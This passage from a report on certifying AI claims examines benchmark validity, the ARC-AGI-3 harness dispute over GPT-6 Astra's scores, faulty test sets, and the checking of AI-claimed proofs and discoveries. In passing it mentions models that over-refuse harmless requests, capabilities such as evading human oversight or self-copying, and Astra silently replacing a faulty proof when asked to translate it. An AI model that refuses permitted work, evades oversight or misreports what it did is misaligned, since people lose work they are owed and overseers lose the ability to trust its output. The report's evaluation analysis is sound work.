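| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

When articles did define the ability, 47.8 percent of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Many designers also chose questions because they were easy to obtain. If a benchmark borrows problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the problems will use easy numbers, and the score will not predict how a model handles harder numbers.

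The lack of statistics matters when a company claims a narrow lead. Suppose one model answers 80 percent of 200 questions correctly and another 84 percent. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 30 percent of the time.

When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles for the review, they agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies publish without peer review, including many of those in product announcements. It shows how seldom designers check validity but not how many benchmarks lack it, since a benchmark may be valid even if its designers gave no evidence for it.

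*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models similarly, and the match should be weaker with a benchmark of something else. The study dropped eight benchmarks that had technical problems or scores too close together. Among the rest, rankings on knowledge tests matched those on reasoning tests about as well as reasoning tests matched each other. Safety benchmarks with the same label, however, often ranked the models differently. In one comparison, the scoring method was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than the ability they were supposed to measure.

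One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. In a typical question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new commercial model, so a certificate based on it might reward general ability and reveal little about bias.

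One possible explanation for these correlations is that a general ability raises a model's scores on every capability test, much as a strong student does well in several subjects. Another is that safety has several parts that need not rise together. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that existing statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores often recover little more than model size. His method, which accounts for size separately, better predicted results on unfamiliar tests.

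Public benchmarks also have gaps in coverage. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 public benchmark questions with the capabilities listed in the European Union's AI Act. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself. Companies and governments may test for these capabilities privately, but an outsider could not use the public benchmarks to certify that a model lacks them.

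Careful design can produce a better test. For example, "over-refusal" benchmarks catch models that turn down harmless requests, which ordinary refusal tests miss. Desai and colleagues found that models that do well on one of these two kinds of test tend to do badly on the other. Bean and colleagues judged the GSM8K problem set generally valid as a test of school arithmetic, although some models had probably seen its questions in training. They had more doubts about it as a test of logical reasoning. A certifier could approve only the narrower claim, as the FDA did with IDx-DR.

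### Many uses and short lives

A narrow certificate also partly answers the objection that a general-purpose model has no single use to approve. The steam engine was also a general-purpose machine, driving mills, mine pumps and locomotives as well as boats. Congress started by certifying passenger steamers, where explosions were killing people, rather than all steam engines. It could do so because a steamer's purpose was obvious, whereas customers find uses for an AI model that its developer never tested.

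Most American engineering licences do not name a specialty, so engineers must judge what they are competent to do and can lose their licence if they take on work beyond that. Nobody can discipline AI models this way, but a law could hold developers responsible for the uses they advertise.

The short life of each model is a harder problem. If examiners need three years to update a test, as the engineers did, most of the models it was written for will be gone by then. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, found a similar conflict in cybersecurity, where more detailed certificates tend to expire sooner. The boiler law dealt with change through yearly inspections, and the FDA through a protocol for software updates. An AI certifier could adopt both but would have to work much faster.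 It could also certify a company's testing procedures, which change more slowly than its models.

### Evidence, disasters and political will

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a model once it is on sale. Desai and colleagues needed only about 1,050 hours of processor time for all their tests. But they could not examine unreleased models, and a company can tell much better than anyone else whether the test questions were in its training data. Drug makers also hold most of the evidence about their drugs, and the FDA gets that evidence by refusing to approve a drug without it. The boiler law gave inspectors access in the same way.

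Expertise is harder to obtain by law. The 1852 act required inspectors with practical knowledge of ships and steam engines, so the government had to recruit from the trade. An AI certifier would also have to hire many of its examiners from the companies it examines, and would need rules about the shares they own and the jobs they take afterward. This would make certification more expensive and its independence harder to defend, but steamboat inspection worked despite the same problem.

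Another explanation is that no AI disaster has yet forced a law, but disasters have not reliably led to laws in other fields. They led to many of the rules in medicine, insurance and steam travel, yet after an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, a bill in Congress failed. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* presents British boiler explosions as a correction to histories that dwell on successful reforms. The explosions killed many people and led to official inquiries and frequent calls for action, but reform did not follow as it had in the United States. The medical register and the Texas licence came about without any single disaster. A disaster can win votes for a law, but someone still has to know what the law should require, so the most useful result of the *Helen McGregor* explosion may have been the research it prompted.

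The remaining explanation is that governments have chosen not to act, as the US federal government has so far by refusing to license AI. This is true but does little to explain why they made that choice, and the other explanations supply some of the reasons. Deciding to act would not be enough either. Texas did act, but its law exempted nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software.

### One certifier or many

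Any certifier, public or private, would face some of these obstacles. It would need a test that measures what the certificate claims, access to the evidence and a way to keep up with new versions. Ten competing certifiers that relied on BBQ to measure bias would all make the same mistake. Any certifier would also struggle to find experts, and ten would have to compete for them.

Other obstacles mainly affect a single central body. It would need to understand every important use of a general-purpose model, from contract review to medical advice, while separate certifiers could each specialize in one. It would also have to settle on one meaning of "harmlessness", whereas several certifiers could each publish their own and let buyers choose. If the government refuses to act, a central authority has no power to withhold permission. Private bodies could still issue voluntary certificates, although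 the software engineering examination suggests that few may want them.

A different danger of having many certifiers is that companies will shop for the most lenient one. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warned of this "race to the bottom" and discussed accrediting certifiers and removing those that perform badly. It also cautioned that setting the bar for accreditation too high would keep out new firms with better methods.

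Local certifiers may also be unable to control a product that moves between jurisdictions. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but *The Future Of An Explosion*, in *Invention & Technology*, describes these laws as virtually ineffective because they covered only journeys within a state. The 1852 act combined a national standard with local examiners. According to Stein's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (1992), it named 25 port districts with two inspectors each, and nine supervising inspectors oversaw them. Under a similar arrangement for AI, one body could write the rules for evidence and accredit the examiners, and specialists in law or medicine could run the tests in their own fields.

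## Benchmark scores: GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The foundation is a non-profit that designs the ARC-AGI benchmarks and runs them on new models. It wants to measure how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Both scores are genuine, and they differ mainly because the foundation ran the model in two different harnesses. OpenAI used the higher score in its announcement.

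### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games in which the player must work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, explains that the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that players can't rely on knowledge from elsewhere. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require players to combine what they have learned. The foundation has published 25 games as a demonstration and withheld 110. It tests commercial models on 55 of the withheld games, the "semi-private" set. The companies' servers receive these games during the test, but the companies agree not to store them.

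The score depends on how many actions a model needs. For each level, the foundation takes roughly the median number of actions among first-time human players who finished it, and compares the model with that baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, and add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 47 percent. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

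The foundation says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100 percent. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two finished every level. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. The human baseline also leaves out players who failed a level, so a model that matches it does as well as the people who succeeded.

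### What the harness changed

To play one of these games, a model receives the grid, reasons about it, and sends back a move, often hundreds of times. Between moves, it retains only what the harness returns. A dispute over what the harness returns began in July 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5, from its rival Anthropic, scored 30.2 percent.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed Sol's low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. This left Sol with its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called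 compaction, summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The foundation had good reason to test models without a harness, because a harness can contain a strategy that a human worked out, and the score then partly measures that person's work. In one game, an older Claude model scored zero by itself and 97.1 percent with a harness from Duke University, but in another game it scored zero with or without the harness. The foundation had therefore promised in *ARC-AGI-3* that official scores would use no harness. OpenAI's experiment showed that this was not really possible, because software that deletes old messages is also a harness.

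François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, partly accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer could use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

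The foundation tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

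| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

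Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. For these games, remembering earlier work evidently mattered more than thinking longer about each move. The adapter runs were also cheaper, presumably because the model did not have to work out the game from scratch each time.

The two headline scores come from different effort settings because each is the best of six. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

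### The comparable score and the advertised one

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, a gain of 55 points in about two months. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, and its results table put Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for Sol and 30.2 percent for Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, with two settings changed to match real use better, and said that the changes did not specifically target the test. Readers who missed the footnote would have seen a gain of 92 points over Sol.

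Some journalists missed it too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage repeated the mismatched comparison, and notes that any developer can use the features in the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers. That seems too strong, because rivals can build similar memory features even though they cannot run OpenAI's system on their own models.

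The 99.9 percent is arguably the more useful figure for a customer who will run Astra with those features switched on, because it measures the model and its software together. It becomes misleading when it is compared with a competitor's score from a test run with less supporting software.

The July scores had a similar problem. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3 percent beat Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. Its April paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while a November version of its testing policy describes the public games as harder. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones, which fits the April description, so the comparison probably favored Sol.

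At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. The foundation agreed that Astra had beaten its human baseline, since in the adapter harness at maximum effort the model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels. But it wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. No choice of harness would settle whether the games measure general intelligence, which is a question of construct validity.

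The foundation promised to report results from both harnesses from then on, with clear labels. But by 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Astra at 99.95 percent, omitting the 62.7 percent score and the name of the harness. The same table listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. The best score when the benchmark was released in March had been 0.5 percent. A certificate based on this table would no longer help a buyer choose between the leading models.

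### What a certifier would have fixed in advance

In the IDx-DR eye-screening trial, a contractor locked the software and the researchers set the passing thresholds before seeing any results. A certifier of ARC-AGI-3 scores would likewise have needed to settle at least four things in advance.

The foundation changed its rule from no harness in April to two harnesses in September, after a company whose model had scored badly complained. The change was probably an improvement, but a certifier would have consulted all the companies and then retested the older models under the new rule, so that Sol and Opus 5 would also have scores from the adapter.

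The foundation's November testing policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* stated in September that it showed only systems below that amount. All 12 of Astra's runs cost more, the cheapest $17,332. The foundation did not explain the exception when it published the results. Enforcing the limit would have left Astra with no score, which would have helped nobody, but a smaller company could reasonably ask whether it would get the same exception.

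The number of attempts matters because a company can quote the best one. The foundation runs each setting only once. In the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2 percent) than with low effort (17.5 percent). The difference may be real or due to luck, and only repeated runs could show which. TNW reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement, sent to journalists before the launch, gave Astra's score as 98.6 percent. That figure matches the adapter result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better result at high effort. A certifier would have required OpenAI to name the setting beforehand.

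Finally, a certifier would have controlled the wording, as the FDA controls a drug's label. An accurate certificate would not mention AGI and might read: "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in one run on the 55 semi-private games, at high effort with retained reasoning and compaction. Its best score in the Standard harness was 62.7 percent."

Published scores can also change without an explanation. According to TNW, *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI also thought late changes were routine, but suggested that companies should have to say what changed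 when they revise a published figure.

### When the test has wrong answers

Even a perfectly run test can give a misleading score if its questions are faulty. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors that affected 42 percent of them. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, so each is worth more than two percentage points. Among the figures that changed on OpenAI's launch page, Claude Fable 5.1's score on this tier fell from 87.8 to 78 percent before settling at 83. The initial fall equals about four problems.

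OpenAI found faults in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. It had a motive to look for tests that unfairly lowered its models' scores, and tasks that models often failed were the right place to look. Auditing only those tasks would be much less likely to find tests that accept bad repairs.

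A second OpenAI audit in 2026 covered SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and estimated that about 30 percent of its 731 tasks were faulty. That would be about 219 tasks, leaving 512 sound ones. A model that scores 80.3 percent has passed 587 tasks. If it passed all 219 faulty tasks, it passed 368 of the sound ones, or 71.9 percent. At the other extreme, it could have passed every sound task and 75 of the faulty ones. Its success rate on sound tasks is therefore between 71.9 and 100 percent.

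An outsider would need the model's result on each task and a list of the faulty tasks to narrow that range. The kind of fault also matters. If a test is too lenient, a model may pass with a bad repair. If a test requires a detail missing from the instructions, a model that passes may have guessed well or may remember the original solution from its training data. Removing the faulty tasks could also change the ranking of two models with similar scores, and the 30 percent figure alone isn't enough to tell which would rank higher.

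### Two earlier disputes

FrontierMath had already caused an argument about independence. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with around 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and admitted that it should have been more open. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after publicizing the higher score, Epoch tested it and got about 10 percent. The lower score did not show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, and the two tests used different amounts of computing and different sets of problems.

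The other dispute concerned LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public was later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its own rules. According to TNW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged its results.

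That month *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by academic and industry researchers, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. Picking the best of many versions inflates a score even if all are equally good. If random error typically moves each rating by 10 points, the highest of 27 equal versions will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena replied that any company could test models before release, and disputed the paper's estimate of how much this helped. Equal access answers the charge of favouritism, but it does not remove the inflation, and companies with more versions to test still gain more.

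### How well the private owners did

A reasonable defence of the present arrangement is that people found and published these errors without a central authority. The foundation began reporting results from a second harness about five weeks after OpenAI's complaint. LMArena changed its rules within days of the Llama 4 dispute. Epoch corrected the hardest tier of FrontierMath about 11 months after launching it, and published a score for o3 that embarrassed its funder. By comparison, the FDA took 50 years to act on oral phenylephrine, an ineffective decongestant. A central certifier might also have been slower to allow the adapter harness and to retire a benchmark that had become too easy.

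The ARC Prize Foundation also has more safeguards than many examiners. It accepts donations from AI companies but discloses them, and staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it. A panel of three academics reviews its methods, but not individual results. It publishes its testing software and recordings of models playing the games, so outsiders can check more than the final score.

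These safeguards work best when the owner of the benchmark holds the evidence. The foundation could run Astra itself, so it could publish the lower score even if OpenAI objected, but it could not make OpenAI include that score in the announcement. If a company breaks the foundation's rules, the foundation can remove the result, say so publicly and ban the company from future tests, but the company can still sell the model and advertise its own figures. Epoch could not verify from outside whether OpenAI had kept its promise about the FrontierMath problems. None of these organisations could require a company to open its training data, hand over every score it had discarded, or correct an old advertisement after a benchmark turned out to be faulty.

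## Claims of scientific discovery: proofs, contests and an enzyme

When an AI company claims a discovery, the field may already have ways to check it. Mathematicians have referees and proof-checking software, contests have judges, and biologists can repeat each other's experiments. But these checks mainly test whether the finding is true, rather than whether the AI made it.

### A fluid that speeds up without limit

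The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether the equations allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that an unreleased model had settled the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would resolve the problem. A and B hold that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D hold that it can break down. OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D. In its solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, whose total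 energy stays finite.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to rewrite the argument in Lean and check it.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language with software that checks mathematical proofs written in it. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and each step of the proof as code, and Lean rejects any step that does not follow from what came before. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry" while they work, so a finished proof must contain no "sorry" and no extra assumptions. Lean checks every line, including those where a tired referee might miss an error. Passing this check is therefore strong evidence that a proof is correct, even when an unreliable AI wrote it.

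Lean does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one people wanted to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and it has been open since the eighteenth century. If a programmer mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd", Lean would accept a very short proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. In the Navier–Stokes problem, a comparable mistake would be to omit the condition that the outside force stays smooth, because an author could then make the fluid infinitely fast by pushing it infinitely hard. Somebody who knows both Lean and fluid equations has to read the definitions and the final statement, which is far less work than reading the whole proof.

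OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes code, so outsiders can run it independently, audit its assumptions and check whether it states C and D. But according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), nobody outside the company had announced by 20 September that they had done all three.

OpenAI arranged such a comparison for its next Millennium claim. In October it announced that a model had solved half of a problem about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed in November that the Lean code matched that half of the problem. They released the code, about a million lines, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they did not claim "to fully understand". OpenAI chose the panel, but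 that matters less because the code is public and any qualified person can repeat the comparison.

### The proof in the code and the proof in the paper

Readers might assume that a successful Lean check also confirms the written proof published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, used a school-level example to show why it may not. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave Astra a faulty proof of this, which factors the expression as

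(x − 1)(x + 1)²

At x = 0 this product is −1, but the expression equals 1, so the factors are wrong. The correct ones are

(x − 1)²(x + 1)

and neither of these is negative when x is at least −1. When they asked Astra to turn the faulty proof into Lean, it wrote a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. The check established that the statement was true, and the original proof was still wrong.

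They then compared parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the code and found two mismatches. One is in a lemma that limits the size of a solution's derivatives, which measure how sharply the solution varies. The paper's version uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the code's version uses five, so the code proves a weaker result.

This mismatch looks harmless. Both versions add up contributions from waves of every frequency, and the total must be finite. The number of waves with frequency near n grows in proportion to n. With four extra derivatives, each contributes at most a constant times 1/n³, provided an earlier bound in the paper is right. The total is then at most a multiple of

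1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which is finite. The fifth derivative makes the terms shrink faster than they need to. The second mismatch goes deeper. For an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, the code proves a different bound by a substantially different method.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the code supports the theorem, but the paper still needs ordinary refereeing.

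Their paper also argues that no computer method can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving all possible ambiguities is harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. The limit applies to methods that must work for every text, so specialists can still compare one paper with one piece of code. Bastounis and colleagues did this, although they found the work delicate and very slow.

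### The Clay Institute's conditions

The institute has its own certification process, set out in Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). It does not accept solutions sent to it directly. Before it will consider one:

- a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or another outlet the institute approves, must have published it;
- at least two years must have passed since publication;
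- mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

If the institute then thinks the solution merits a detailed look, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. The solution must also answer the question in the official description, so a proof of a closely related result does not count. If a journal published OpenAI's paper in January 2027, the institute could award the prize in January 2029 at the earliest. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money.

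In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the prize process "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" that it had been settled. The institute acknowledged that it wrote the rules when formal checking was much less developed, but stood by their principles, which concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

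NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". By December 2026, OpenAI's theorem had passed a computer check and most mathematicians who commented thought it was true, but the institute had not yet accepted it.

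A second claim came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Reports conflict on who has checked it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the code states the real problem. Both could be accurate if the specialists had checked only that the code runs.

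On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted another Navier–Stokes paper, which claims that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Part of the evidence, a numerical certificate, was still unreleased.

Unlike the FDA, the Clay Institute can withhold only a prize, so it cannot stop a company from announcing a result. Its two-year delay also does less harm than a delay in approving a drug, because mathematicians can study a proof in the meantime, but two years would be too long to wait for a certificate on a commercial AI model.

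### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. One manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

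If two referees spent one working week on each manuscript, the job would take 1,444 weeks of work, or about 30 years for one person. Formal proofs greatly reduce that work because people can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement. Manuscripts without formal proofs present the difficulty that OpenAI had described in February. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented the company's attempts at ten research problems, said that correctness in such problems is "hard to establish without expert review". At a Royal Society meeting in October, the Lean specialist Kevin Buzzard complained that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

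### Marking the Mathematical Olympiad

Contest judges have an easier task than referees, because they have a marking scheme and the problems already have known solutions. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

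The organisers' own markers graded DeepMind's answers. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade its model's answers, and published the answers so that others could check them. Whether a proof is correct does not depend on who marks it, but the points for a partly correct or badly explained proof depend on the organisers' marking scheme, which was not public. The gold threshold that year was 35, so losing one point would have meant silver.

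Even official grading covered only the answers. The organisers said they could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped the models. A company might also submit the best of many attempts, which a reader would need to know before comparing the model with a student who submits only one.

In 2026 companies claimed perfect scores. A single deducted point would make such a claim false, so the grading must be exact. The claim deserves the same trust as DeepMind's 2025 result only if the organisers, or others using their marking scheme, did the grading.

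### Who made the discovery

OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes project describes a good deal of human direction. Staff chose the problems and suggested which statements to try. When a smaller group of agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups, including the group that succeeded. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together.

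Whether other people's unpublished work also contributed is in dispute. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later learned that the rumour related to work by Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. Their Codex sessions contained drafts. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer, though he stressed that he was making no accusation.

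OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Comparing the finished proofs cannot settle this, because different proofs can share an early idea. An investigator would need the training data and all 2.7 million of the agents' messages. Outsiders had the same difficulty checking OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath.

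The Clay Institute's rules would not fill the gap. They require the institute to consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier, but a draft in a private Codex session is unpublished. The institute also won't consider supplementary material from a solution's author.

Borrowed ideas are easier to trace when their source is published. In August, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra on problems where, it said, the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The experts could discover this within days because the earlier papers were available to read.

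Alpöge described his own part in the Riemann proof in unusual detail. He wrote that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He admitted that his summary of those steps "might make zero sense". His account is candid, but he works for the company that makes Claude, and only the record of his exchanges with Claude could confirm it.

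Biology has a similar dispute. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. Other laboratories can test the finding by making the enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and measuring what they do. However, a research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since "helped discover" might mean anything from tidying up the group's analysis to supplying the central idea.

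One way to find out would be to give the same version of Claude only the literature published before the work began, without the Copenhagen findings, and see how far it gets. An outside laboratory could do this only if Anthropic still offered that version and the model had not learned the answer in training. Repeating the Navier–Stokes project would be harder because the model is unreleased and the computing is expensive. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* cites an estimate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz of about $22 million for the computing at retail prices.

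Without such an experiment, anyone trying to establish Claude's contribution would need dated transcripts of the researchers' conversations with it and the laboratory notes from before those conversations. Anthropic and its collaborators hold those records. A journal could ask to see them before publishing the work, but a company can announce a discovery without publishing in a journal.

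## Evaluators and regulators that check AI claims now

Some organisations test frontier models before the public can use them. The best known are METR, a Californian non-profit, and two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. All three depend on AI companies' consent for most of what they see.

### Two government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023 and funds with taxes, tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber attacks or biological weapons. No British law obliges a company to hand over a model, so AISI negotiates access with each developer. It does not regulate companies or declare models safe.

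The American centre (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes voluntary technical standards. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements that let the centre test their models before and after release.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so neither institute needs permission to test one. In September 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and compared them unfavourably with American ones. Outsiders can check much of that work by testing the same models. But CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American industry, so it may have an interest in the result even without a financial interest in the companies.

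Both institutes withhold some of what they learn. According to UK AISI's summary, its Canadian counterpart argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold hazardous material, such as test questions about weapons. Publishing those questions could help attackers, and developers could train models on them. Readers then have to trust the institute about what they cannot see.

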